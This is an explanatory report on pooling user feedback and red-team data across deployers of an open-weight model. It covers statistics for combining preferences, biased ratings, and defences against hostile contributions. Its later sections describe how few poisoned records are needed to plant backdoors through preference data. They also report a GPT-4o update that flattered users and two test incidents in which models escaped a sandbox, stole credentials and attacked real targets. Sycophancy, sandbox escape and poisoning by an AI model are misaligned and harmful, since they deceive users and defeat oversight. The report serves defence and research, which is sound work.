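| Deployer | Share preferring caution | Log-odds | Variance | Fixed-effect weight | Random-effects weight |
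|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical assistant | 80% | 1.386 | 0.00625 | 5.8% | 33.2% |
| Coding tool | 30% | −0.847 | 0.00048 | 76.2% | 33.4% |
| General assistant | 55% | 0.201 | 0.00202 | 18.0% | 33.4% |

The fixed-effect average is −0.529, which converts back to 37%. This is almost the same result as adding the votes, because the coding tool still has three quarters of the weight. Q is 1,063, when chance alone would give about 2. I² is therefore 1,061 / 1,063, or 99.8%. The denominator in the formula for τ² is 1,056, so τ² is 1,061 / 1,056, or about 1.005.

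That is far larger than any of the three variances, so the random-effects weights are almost equal. The new average is 0.244, or 56%, and the model would now learn to prefer cautious answers. The standard error is one divided by the square root of the summed weights, or 0.580. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the average, from −0.892 to 1.380, or 29% to 80%.

Even this interval is probably too narrow, because three deployers provide little information about how much deployers in general differ. The Hartung–Knapp–Sidik–Jonkman adjustment, which Deeks and colleagues discuss, accounts for that uncertainty and widens the interval to between 7% and 95%. They note that the adjustment can make the interval too wide when there are very few studies. Neither interval establishes whether users of a typical deployer prefer caution.

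I² can also exaggerate a disagreement when samples are large. If three deployers each collected 10,000 votes and got 50%, 52% and 54%, I² would be 94%, yet the difference would hardly matter for training. Looking at τ² or the vote percentages themselves is safer.

Here the percentages point in opposite directions, and Deeks and colleagues warn that quoting any average may mislead in such cases. Every weighted average of the three lies between 30% and 80%, so the result depends on the choice of weights. Giving everyone direct answers would match 8,100 of the 13,000 votes, but four in five medical users would get the answer they liked less. Giving everyone cautious answers would match only 4,900. If each deployer followed its own majority, the total would be 8,900, which is 800 more than with direct answers for everyone. That gain comes entirely from the medical and general assistants, and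 the coding tool's users lose nothing.

Medical researchers have made this mistake with patients. *Combining treatment effects from mixed populations in meta-analysis* (Wheaton, Gsteiger and colleagues, 2025) describes two drugs for advanced colorectal cancer, cetuximab and panitumumab, which doctors at first gave to patients regardless of genetic status. In 2009, researchers reanalysed the trials and found that patients with mutations in the KRAS gene lived no longer on the drugs than on chemotherapy, which the average over all patients had hidden. One method in the review treats the result of a mixed trial as an average of the effects in two groups, weighted by the number of patients in each.

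The same reasoning could explain the general assistant's 55% figure in the example. If half of the assistant's votes concerned medical questions and half concerned code, and its users had the same preferences as the other deployers' users, 55% of its votes would favor caution. The three groups of users would then not disagree, and one reward model could serve them all, because it takes the prompt as input and could score caution highly on medical questions and poorly on code.

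Three totals can't confirm this explanation, because the medical assistant's customers may just be more cautious. Statisticians use the term ecological bias for the error of inferring individuals' behaviour from differences between groups. Burke and colleagues found an example in ten trials of blood pressure treatment. The treatment's effect seemed to depend clearly on age when analysts mixed comparisons between trials with comparisons within them, but the evidence within trials was too weak to support that conclusion. Comparing medical and coding questions among the general assistant's own users could avoid this error, but it requires individual records or at least separate counts for each topic.

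### A reward model with a term for each deployer

Some disagreement will remain even between users who ask the same question. A one-stage analysis of preference pairs can allow for it by adding a term for each deployer to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B at deployer d) = σ( r(A) − r(B) + u_d(A) − u_d(B) )

The score r is common to all deployers, and u_d is deployer d's adjustment to it. The adjustment has to depend on the response, because a fixed bonus for each deployer would cancel out when two responses are compared. In practice, u_d would depend on measurable features of a response, such as how cautious it is. In the example above, the shared score favours the cautious answer by 0.244. The medical assistant's adjustment adds 1.142 to that margin, the coding tool's subtracts 1.092 and the general assistant's subtracts 0.044.

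*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) fitted a statistical model of this kind with demographic groups in place of deployers. It asked 23,404 people in Britain and the United States to chat with two unnamed language models and compare them. Each of the 28 language models had a shared score, plus adjustments for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics. Age mattered most, with a model's rank in an age group differing from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for politics and 1.3 for ethnicity. One Mistral model came first among Americans under 35 and tenth among British people aged 55 and over.

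Small deployers need more care, because a handful of votes can produce an extreme estimate. Partial pooling moves each deployer's estimate towards the average, and it moves the least certain estimates furthest:

estimate for d = μ + τ² / (τ² + v_d) × (θ̂_d − μ)

Here μ is the random-effects average. Suppose a small clinic joins the pool, and nine of its ten users prefer the cautious answer. Its log-odds are 2.197, with a variance of 1.11. With μ and τ² taken from the three larger deployers, the fraction is 0.47, so the clinic's log-odds fall roughly halfway to μ and its estimate drops from 90% to 76%. The same formula changes the medical assistant's 80% by about 0.1 percentage points.

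Partial pooling makes the estimate for a small deployer, such as a clinic, less noisy, but it also pulls that estimate towards the preferences of programmers using other deployments, who have little in common with the clinic's patients. It would be better to group the medical deployers and move the clinic's estimate towards their average. Someone has to choose the groups, ideally before seeing the results.

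These methods can't supply information that the votes lack. Participants declared a tie 10% of the time when Petrova and colleagues asked which model was better overall, but 65% of the time when asked about trust, ethics and safety. The models may be about equally safe, or ordinary conversations may rarely test their safety. In either case, a larger pool of ordinary comparisons would improve estimates of what users like much faster than estimates of what is safe.

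### Thumbs, stars and pairwise choices

Deployers also collect feedback in different forms. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, combine thumbs with pairwise choices by treating a thumb as a comparison between the response and an invisible threshold. They use a normal curve, but the idea also works with the logistic function:

P(thumbs up at deployer d) = σ( b_d × (r(A) − t_d) )

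The threshold t_d is how good a response must be before a typical user of deployer d approves of it, and b_d measures how consistently users apply that standard. Star ratings need a separate threshold for each step up the scale. *MAVRL* (2026), a method for learning from several kinds of feedback, similarly uses ratings only for their order. It ranks a four-star response above a two-star one but doesn't assume that the first is twice as good. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) presents another model that learns one set of scores from ratings and comparisons together.

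When users of different deployers rate no responses in common, differences in response quality can't be told apart from differences in users' thresholds for giving a thumbs up. If 70% of a medical assistant's ratings are thumbs up and a coding tool gets 50%, the medical assistant may give better answers or have more generous users. Having users of both deployers rate the same few dozen responses could separate these explanations. Pairwise choices avoid the problem because a user's threshold doesn't affect which of two responses they prefer.

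Without separate thresholds, a reward model can learn to recognise the deployer instead of judging the response. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes this failure in a chatbot service that trained reward models on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The ratio of positive to negative ratings differed greatly between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the reward models could predict ratings by detecting the type of use, regardless of response quality. The team now uses these models only as an extra signal when ranking candidate responses, and no longer trains directly against their scores.

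Goldberger and Rudi argue that ratings are a cheap way to separate good items from bad ones, while comparisons are better at ordering items of similar quality. A pool could use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings its members already have to find questions that a model often answers badly, then collect new responses to those questions and pay pharmacists or other experts to compare them.

### Who rates, and who contributes

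The calculations so far treat the votes as a fair sample of each deployer's users, but few users vote, and those who do are often unusually pleased or annoyed. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed system where only 34% of ratings were positive but true quality was estimated at 83%.

A small example shows why this is hard to correct. Suppose a deployer has 1,000 conversations about one topic and receives 30 thumbs up and 70 thumbs down. If a tenth of all users click, whether satisfied or not, then 300 of the 1,000 were satisfied. But if 4% of satisfied users and 28% of dissatisfied users click, 750 were satisfied. Both cases produce exactly the same clicks. The share of satisfied users is:

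q = U / (U + D / κ)

U and D are the numbers of thumbs up and down, and κ is how many times more likely a dissatisfied user is to click than a satisfied one. Changing κ from 1 to 7 raises the estimated share of satisfied users from 30% to 75%, and the clicks contain no information about κ.

Analysts often reweight an unrepresentative sample. If coding questions make up half of all conversations but a tenth of the ratings, they count each coding rating more heavily. This corrects for some topics attracting more ratings than others, but not for unhappy users rating more often within a topic. Morandi and Viswanathan tested this on responses from UltraFeedback, using GPT-4's scores to decide which were good and simulating users who rated more often when dissatisfied. By those scores, 62.5% of the responses were good. The raw ratings gave an estimate of 26%, and a model that weighted topics by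 their true frequency gave 36%. Adding assumptions about how often satisfied and dissatisfied users rate responses raised the estimate to 55%, with an interval of 38% to 72%.

That improvement came partly from assumptions that matched the simulation. The researchers assumed that about 7% of satisfied users click, the midpoint of the range they had used to generate the data. When they simulated users who clicked equally often whether satisfied or not, the same assumptions produced an estimate that was off by 12.5 points, while the raw ratings were off by only 2.5. Morandi and Viswanathan say that operators can get the necessary rates from their own feedback records, but those records don't show how many satisfied users stayed silent, only how many people clicked.

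A deployer can estimate κ by reviewing a random sample of conversations, whether or not anyone rated them, and comparing the share of good responses with the clicks. A sample of 400 would be enough to estimate that share to within about five percentage points, if the reviewers judge as users would. This takes far less work than reviewing every conversation, and a pool could require it from every member.

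Selection also affects which responses users reward. The *CharacterFlywheel* team found that people often leave no thumbs rating when a chatbot asks a clarifying question and rate the final answer instead, so the ratings penalise clarifying questions. Users also tend to rate at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common, which rewards flattery. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a related problem: users seldom give Meta's assistant a "love" reaction for a refusal, even a justified one, so a reward model trained on these reactions sometimes scored valid refusals too low. Filtering out the misleading examples with a safety classifier helped only slightly. The researchers used a separate reward model for safety, which is probably the better approach for pooled feedback too.

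Which deployers join the pool also biases the results. In medicine, some researchers refuse to share their data, and Wheaton and colleagues warn that the results will be biased if refusals are related to what the trials found. A company whose assistant has caused serious harm has an obvious reason to stay out of a pool. Weighting votes can make up for having too few hospitals, but only if at least one hospital contributes. Medical statisticians sometimes fill such gaps by combining individual records from some studies with summary results from others. Hospitals that can't release conversations might still release counts by topic.

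The operator must also decide whom the weights should represent. Petrova and colleagues adjusted their results to match the British and American censuses, but no census exists for the users of an open-weight model. Weighting by number of conversations would give more influence to large deployers, while weighting by likely harm would give more to medical ones. Both choices are defensible, so the operator should publish its choice before anyone sees which responses win.

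### Is disagreement an error?

Some researchers treat the disagreement that better samples cannot settle as error. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) assumes that each response has one true reward and that people differ in how reliably they recognise it. Reliable people usually choose the better response, while unreliable or hostile people may tend to choose the worse one. A model that estimates reliability can give more weight to good judges. This makes sense for the warfarin question, because customers who prefer the false reassurance are mistaken, however many of them there are.

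For the three deployers, this approach implies that most users of one product judge worse than chance. If the cautious answer is truly better, that product is the coding tool, and if the direct answer is better, it is the medical assistant. The votes fit both possibilities equally well, so the analyst would have to decide in advance whose judgement to trust.

Others regard disagreement as a difference of values that training should preserve. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that, of the PRISM participants who asked for truthfulness, some wanted sources, some expert opinion and some unpopular views. Many participants also separated what a model should do by default from what it should do on request, which a choice between two responses can't express. The researchers think a single reward model is unlikely to capture such differences. Their evidence is limited because the answers averaged 40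 words and two people coding the same answers agreed only moderately.

Each position fits some of the data, and a pool's operators could test which applies to a given disagreement. They could ask the same people again a week later, since careless clicks should change more often than settled preferences. They could also explain the bleeding risk to people who chose the direct answer about ibuprofen. If most of them switch, they had lacked a fact. If programmers still prefer short answers after reading the case for caution, their preference is probably genuine, and the operators should keep it separate.

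A disagreement can also persist when one side's preference is dangerous. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite a proposal for "personalisation within bounds", in which people adapt a model to their own tastes within rules set by the wider community. For a pool, this would mean keeping deployers' preferences about tone, length and caution separate, and having qualified reviewers decide questions such as whether warfarin and ibuprofen are safe together. The hard cases lie between the two, such as how strongly a general assistant should warn an adult about a legal but risky activity. No statistical method can decide these cases, so the pool's written policy on overruling preferences would have to cover them.

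## How can bad or hostile contributions be kept out?

A pool will receive bad records for three reasons, and each needs its own remedy. Some customers click carelessly, others sincerely prefer answers that flatter or mislead them, and a few may deliberately vote for false or dangerous answers to change the model that everyone in the pool will use. Software can remove many careless labels, but it is much less effective against the other two problems, because a sincere vote contains no careless error to detect and a hostile record can look normal.

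### Careless labels

People who compare the same two responses often disagree. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives early figures of 73% agreement between researchers and 72.6% between paid labellers, even after screening. In a later sample of 300 prompts, *TaP* (2025) found agreement of nearly 80%. These figures look better than they are, since two people choosing at random between two responses would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

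κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement rate and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. If chance agreement is 50%, then 73% agreement gives a kappa of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement. For ratings on a scale, researchers often use a weighted version that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

Checking ratings makes them much more consistent. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that agreement between raters on helpfulness (weighted kappa) rose from 0.465 to 0.706 in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset after at least two people had reviewed each rating. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports 0.890 for the dataset's successor. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found only 0.268 in MultiPref, where four people judged each pair and opinions diverged on about 39% of pairs. Some of the gain from checking may come from removing honest dissent. Even so, users who click a thumbs icon get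 no training and no reviewer, so their labels are probably near the low end of this range.

Random errors do limited damage. If 80% of customers prefer the warning about warfarin and a fifth of all clicks land on the wrong response, the recorded share is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. The preference looks weaker, but the recorded majority still favors the warning, and a larger pool measures it more precisely. However, careless errors are often biased in one direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many labels record opinions people invented on the spot. When they removed the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. More data of the same kind wouldn't correct an error like that.

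Keeping only strong judgements doesn't help much either. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested whether strong judgements by some HelpSteer3 annotators predicted another annotator's choice. Agreement was only 3.65 percentage points higher where the evidence was strong than where it was weak.

Most automatic cleaning instead uses a model to decide which labels look wrong. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 methods on four datasets. Some methods have GPT-4o score both responses, some use reward models, and others filter by properties of the text, such as prompt complexity. Several come in two versions, one that removes suspicious pairs and one that swaps their labels. Yeh and Li trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on each cleaned dataset, then used a separate reward model to score the trained model's responses. The table shows average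 scores for some of the methods, where higher is better.

| Dataset | No cleaning | GPT-4o removes pairs | Most of six reward models object: remove | Most object: swap | All six object: remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 6.11 | 7.29 | 7.01 | 6.28 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.19 | 4.25 | 4.03 | 4.05 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 6.93 | 8.48 | 3.18 | 3.27 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 5.66 | 6.83 | 5.46 | 5.21 |

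Removing a pair when most of the six reward models disagreed with its label gave the highest score on every dataset. Swapping the labels usually did worse, and Yeh and Li found a likely reason when they read 50 of the flagged pairs. Many had a poor prompt, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without product data. Both responses were generic or invented, so swapping the labels only rewarded a different bad answer. Movva and colleagues had more success with swapping because they chose which labels to swap by looking for a specific, known fault.

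The majority vote also worked fairly well in other settings. It raised the average score in 30 of 32 tests across eight training algorithms, and in 11 of 16 tests on four other base models. But cleaning can easily lower scores. On HelpSteer2, which human reviewers had already checked, 8 of the 13 methods did worse than no cleaning.

The unanimous rule removes only the pairs that all six reward models object to, which are a subset of the pairs the majority rule removes. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing this smaller set roughly halved the score, while removing the larger set raised it by a third. Label quality alone can't easily explain both changes, so the size of any single gain is somewhat doubtful. The evaluation may also be circular, because reward models chose which pairs to remove and another reward model scored the result.

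Yeh and Li had no list of labels known to be wrong, so they couldn't count how many correct labels they lost. In a pool, the correct labels lost could be those from specialists. For example, six general-purpose reward models could outvote a pharmacist who knows about a rare drug interaction. For medical questions, the operator should send flagged pairs to a qualified reviewer before deleting them.

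### Sincere votes for the wrong answer

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes involving memory, fresher data and user feedback, each of which had looked beneficial alone. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), one change was an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", but calls this an early assessment. Its account includes no experiment that isolates the effect of the clicks, so how much they contributed is unknown.

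OpenAI's automated tests generally gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The user trial measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so it relied on much the same signal that had been used in training. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release. It launched the update because of the users' positive reaction, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

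The release finished on 25 April, and by Sunday the 27th OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's hidden instructions that night, and on Monday it began a rollback to the earlier version that took about 24 hours. OpenAI said in a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user ratings are good.

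Better data cleaning wouldn't have prevented this, because the clicks accurately recorded what users liked. The LMArena votes for unsafe answers also accurately recorded what voters preferred. A pool could make the problem worse if millions of clicks outweighed a few thousand expert judgements, so the operator would need to set the weight of each kind of feedback before training.

Clear instructions to raters may help. NVIDIA told its annotators to judge the substance of a response, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) found that only 5.9% of their written reasons mentioned style and 1.4% mentioned sycophantic factors. But people may not notice, or admit, that flattery swayed them, so a pool should also test models for sycophancy directly. A tester could ask whether warfarin and ibuprofen are safe together, then ask again after stating confidently that they are. A model that changes its answer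 to agree fails the test, even if users enjoy talking to it.

### Poisoned feedback

In a poisoning attack, someone inserts false or hostile data into a training set to change the trained model. Many attacks plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) simulated a malicious annotator who planted a backdoor through preference data. Altering 212 conversations, or 0.5% of the data, cut a reward model's accuracy on prompts with the trigger from 73% to about 43%, which is worse than guessing. Its accuracy on normal prompts didn't fall.

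The assistant trained with that reward model was harder to corrupt. Rando and Tramèr had to alter about 5% of the data before the assistant reliably gave harmful answers to prompts with the trigger, although 3% was enough when they trained for longer or attacked only one topic. DPO, which skips the reward model, may be easier to poison. *SAFER* (2025) cites one study in which poisoning 0.5% of pairs was enough to plant a backdoor through DPO, and another in which swapping 0.3% of labels was enough to manipulate a model.

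Poisoned feedback can shift a model's preferences more than it shifts the responses the model generates. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the pairs used for DPO. The share of cases in which the model favoured the attacker's response rose from 6.5% to 98.7% for one model and from 1.3% to 99.6% for another. But the models produced the attacker's intended responses much less consistently when answering new prompts.

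The attackers in these experiments could alter training records. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested what an ordinary user could achieve with only prompts and the rating buttons in *LLM Hypnosis*. They mixed 100 hostile ratings with 10,000 normal ones and trained a model on them with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation. In multiple-choice tests, the model then chose false financial news 73% of the time, up from 34% without the hostile ratings. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

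The attacks were weaker when the model wrote its own answers. False claims about financial news and invented creatures mostly did not appear, and in a preliminary test with 5,000 hostile records out of 10,000, they appeared in only 16% of answers. Insecure programming habits spread more easily. After training on 2,000 records, 200 of them hostile, the model wrote vulnerable code in 60% of its solutions. With DPO, the false claims about invented creatures appeared in only about 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open-ended ones. These rates are far below the 65% that the same kind of attack achieved with the other algorithm, although Hillel and colleagues call them comparable to their main results.

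### Does a bigger pool dilute the poison?

Adding clean data may not protect a pool from poisoning, because attackers may need only a fixed number of bad records rather than a fixed share of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this when they trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. With 250 poisoned documents, every model produced gibberish after a trigger, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents.

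Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on example answers. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack succeeded, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They didn't use preference votes or test whether the backdoors would survive realistic safety training. Hillel and colleagues used ratings and also found that the number of hostile records mattered more than their share of the data.

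A different attack depended on the share of poisoned data rather than the number of poisoned examples. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, told a model to admire a subject, such as Catholicism, while writing short answers to everyday questions. They deleted every answer that hinted at the subject, but models trained on the rest still came to favour it. When 40% of the answers were poisoned, a mixture of 5,000 worked as well as one of 10,000. One plausible explanation is that clean answers influence a model's general attitudes but do little to counteract a backdoor, because they rarely include its trigger.

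Rando and Tramèr varied the share within a single dataset, so their experiment can't settle the question. Their 5% was also about 2,100 conversations. The difference matters a great deal for a pool of fifty deployers with 20,000 records each:

| Attack | Bad records in the experiment | Needed in the pool if share matters | Needed if number matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt a reward model | 212 (0.5%) | 5,000 | 212 |
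| Corrupt an assistant trained with it | About 2,100 (5%) | 50,000 | About 2,100 |
| Spread a false claim through ratings | 100 (1%) | 10,000 | 100 |

If an attack's success depends on the proportion of bad records in the pool, corrupting the assistant would take all the records of two members and half those of a third. But if it depends on the number of bad records, one careless member could let in enough to corrupt the assistant for everyone. No one has run these attacks on a million pooled records, but an operator would be unwise to rely on good records to dilute the bad ones.

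Each deployer that joins the pool also gives hostile data another way in. If each of fifty deployers independently had a 2% chance of admitting hostile data in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Other deployers in the pool might then train on that data.

Attackers can also combine sources. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned both the example answers used early in post-training and the preference pairs used later. On a small Qwen model, poisoning up to 4% of the early refusal examples had no effect once the model had been trained with DPO on clean pairs. When only the pairs were poisoned, at 1.5%, the attack succeeded on 92.8% of triggered requests. Splitting the poison between 0.5% of the refusal examples (about 22 records) and 1% of the pairs made the attack succeed every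 time.

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that checking each stage separately underestimates the risk. However, they assume that one attacker uses the same trigger at both stages. When they simulated unconnected attackers with different triggers, each trigger had its own effect and the later one dominated. The main danger to a pool is therefore an attacker who has already tampered with a member's model and can also contribute feedback. The pool's operator could not detect that earlier tampering even by checking every preference pair it holds.

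### Comparing contributors

Pooling also lets the operator compare members' ratings, so it can spot unusual ones that a deployer couldn't identify from its own data alone. The operator could train a reward model on 49 members' records and check how well it predicts the fiftieth's ratings. If users elsewhere prefer the warning about ibuprofen and one member's users consistently prefer the false reassurance, that member would stand out.

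A low score should lead to a review, not automatic exclusion, because the member's users may genuinely have different preferences. A member with a good score may still have contributed hostile records. If 250 of its 20,000 records are hostile, they can lower its overall agreement by at most 1.25 percentage points, which is easy to mistake for chance. To find them, the operator would need to read the records to which the other members' reward model assigns the lowest probability.

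Some members may distort their reports without meaning any harm. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes how annotators who understand the rule for combining votes can gain by misreporting their preferences. In the earlier example of three deployers, the random-effects average was 56% support for the cautious answer. If the coding tool's deployer reported 5% support instead of the true 30%, the average would fall to about 39%, and the model would learn to prefer direct answers.

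Taking the median is one form of robust aggregation, which limits how far extreme values can move a result. The median of the three deployers' percentages is 55% whether the coding tool reports 30% or 5%. But the median also limits the effect of extreme values that are reported honestly. If one hospital joined a pool with dozens of coding tools, its patients' preference for caution would barely change the median.

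### Testing the other defences

Some defences work on individual pairs. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, calculate how much damage each pair could do if someone had swapped its label:

s = β · ‖ψ(x, y₊) − ψ(x, y₋)‖

Here ψ turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers, the double bars give the length of the difference between two lists, and β is the same constant as in DPO. In the simple type of model they analyse, swapping a label shifts that pair's training gradient by an amount of size s at every stage of training. A trainer can therefore rank the pairs by s before training and drop the top K, without knowing which ones are hostile. If an attacker has swapped up to K labels among N pairs, the remaining swaps can shift the average gradient by at most K × s₍K₊₁₎ / (N − K), where s₍K₊₁₎ is the largest s left.

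The trainer has to guess K, and dropping pairs biases the result even when nobody has attacked. A gentler version gives high-scoring pairs less weight instead of deleting them. The proofs don't cover full language models, and the team's tests beyond the simple type of model are preliminary. The method may harm safety in particular, because a pair that contrasts a clear refusal with harmful instructions contains two very different responses. Such pairs could easily score high, and the trainer would then drop some of the pairs the pool most needs.

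A pool can cap how many records each member supplies. A cap of 2% of the pool would force an attacker who needs 5% to control at least three members. It would not stop an attack that needs only 100 records. To stop that, the pool would have to limit each member to fewer than 100 records, which would leave a pool of fifty members with fewer than 5,000. Capping individual users is more practical, because with a limit of five ratings each, an attacker would need 20 accounts to submit 100.

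Held-out audits, which test the trained model on data it hasn't seen, can find general damage, but the poisoned reward models in Rando and Tramèr's experiment scored normally on clean data, even with 10% of the training data altered. Inspecting the data may not help either. Draganov and colleagues tried 11 ways of cleaning their poisoned answers, including telling a language model exactly how the attack worked and using another model to paraphrase every answer. None consistently stopped the attack. Using another model to question the trained one sometimes revealed the problem, but less often when the behaviour needed a trigger. In most of these tests every training answer was poisoned, so the result applies most directly to a deployer that trains on only one contributor's answers.

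Provenance records show which deployer supplied each conversation, when, and from which model version and user account. They don't show whether the conversation is genuine, since a dishonest deployer can invent a convincing log. They help once someone discovers a problem, because the operator can then remove everything from that source and retrain.

Pooling only prompts avoids training on other models' responses. It also defends better against poisoning if trusted reviewers rank the new responses to those prompts, because a hostile contributor then controls neither the responses nor their labels. The studies above didn't test this arrangement, and it would be expensive, but it would block most of the attacks they describe. It would protect less well if the operator replaced the reviewers with a reward model trained on the pool's own votes.

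Caps, medians and comparisons between members all fail when records are anonymous, because one attacker can pose as many contributors. For example, compar:IA has no accounts, so its operators can't reliably limit how often one person votes. A pool's operator also can't remove a bad source's records if it can't tell which they are. Content filters, trimming and audits of the trained model still work, but poisoned data gets past these defences most often. Members could avoid these problems without sharing customers' names by replacing each user's identity with a permanent code, so that the operator can count and remove that user's records. But a code that links all of someone's conversations also makes it easier to work out who they are.

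## Can red-team findings and incident reports be pooled?

Red-team findings raise fewer privacy problems than customers' conversations, because testers invent the prompts and can agree to publish them. But anyone who copies a successful attack can use it. Incident reports often describe a real customer, and a court could treat them as evidence against the company that wrote them. Researchers have therefore published hundreds of thousands of attacks, while AI companies have only begun to exchange reports of what went wrong in their own systems.

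### What testers have already published

| Collection | How it began | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's red-team dataset (2022) | Crowdworkers attacked the company's own models over several turns | 38,961 conversations |
| HackAPrompt (2023) | Online contest against three models | Over 600,000 prompts |
| Generative Red Team challenge (2023) | 2,244 visitors to the DEF CON hacking conference tested eight models | Over 17,000 conversations |
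| WildJailbreak (2024) | Software combined tactics found in real chat logs | 262,000 prompts with responses |
| Gray Swan's agent contest (2025) | Contestants attacked 22 AI agents, which can use tools as well as write | 1.8 million attempts, of which over 60,000 succeeded |

The largest collections aren't necessarily the most useful for training. HackAPrompt's contestants mostly tried to make a model print one fixed phrase, so their prompts are good examples of how to override a model's instructions but contain few harmful requests. Anthropic's crowdworkers chose their own harmful topics and rated how well each attack worked, so their data gives trainers more to use.

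WildJailbreak provides the best evidence that records from ordinary use can become safety training data. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and their colleagues searched public chat logs, including WildChat, and found about 5,700 groups of jailbreak tactics that users had tried. They had a language model combine these tactics with harmful requests and added harmless requests that looked like attacks. Models trained on the mixture resisted attacks better, seldom refused harmless requests and lost little general ability. No user's conversation had to go into the training set, because the logs supplied only the tactics and software wrote the training examples.

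A pool of attacks is most useful if an attack on one deployer's model also works on others, but results on this differ. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used an algorithm to find strings of odd characters that made small open models comply with harmful requests. The same strings worked on Google's PaLM 2 for 66% of requests but on Anthropic's Claude 2 for only about 2%. Nicholas Meade and colleagues later tried such strings on 13 open models and found that they transferred inconsistently. The human-written attacks in Gray Swan's contest transferred well between agents from different companies. A plausible explanation is that the algorithm exploits quirks of particular weights, while people exploit behaviors that most models share, such as obeying instructions hidden in a document.

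Testing attacks is cheap, so deployers don't need to predict which ones will transfer. If fifty deployers each ran 10,000 shared attacks at 2,000 tokens per run, they would use a billion tokens in total, which would cost $500 at 50 cents per million. Judging the responses would cost more, especially where a specialist had to read them.

### Keeping attacks from attackers

Security researchers usually tell a software company about a flaw privately and publish the details after the company has fixed it. This works less well for open-weight models, because old copies stay in use. Publishing a working attack could therefore expose some deployers' users for years.

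Secrecy also has limits, because many attacks are already public. Xinyue Shen and colleagues searched forums, chat groups and websites and collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts, which are written to get past a model's safety training. One of the most effective had been online for more than 240 days. Hiding such attacks mainly keeps them from small deployers who don't follow the forums.

Tiered access gives different people different amounts of detail. A pool could divide its red-team data like this:

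| Who has access | What they receive |
|---|---|
| Anyone | The type of attack, the affected model versions, how often it worked, and prompts already in wide circulation |
| Deployers under contract | Working prompts, settings and automatic tests |
| A few vetted safety teams | Attacks that extract dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a weapon |

The pool can often delete the harmful response, because a trainer can generate new ones from the prompt in a secure environment. But each new member increases the risk of a leak, and strict vetting may exclude the independent researchers who find many of the attacks.

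The operator needs information about the attacker to choose a tier. *Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues) examines an OECD reporting format that draft standards for AI incident reports build on. The format has 29 fields covering matters such as who was harmed, but none about the attacker or the weakness involved. An operator who received only those fields would struggle to judge whether a report was safe to publish.

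Bieringer and colleagues also compared nine public collections of AI incidents and flaws as of June 2025. The largest, run by the OECD, had more than 4,500 entries, which came from research papers and the media. Only three of the nine contained cases that an outsider could reproduce, and one of these, LVE, a collection devoted to language models, had just 36 entries. Reproducible cases are scarce partly because companies keep their models and data secret. Open weights remove much of that obstacle, since anyone with the same version can try to repeat the failure. But a deployer that has modified its copy would have to share the modified weights or run the test itself.

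### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from an isolated environment during an internal test of their hacking ability. The models used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to take the test's answers from Hugging Face's servers. Ten days later, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had attacked targets during tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. One attack spread to a real cybersecurity company, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

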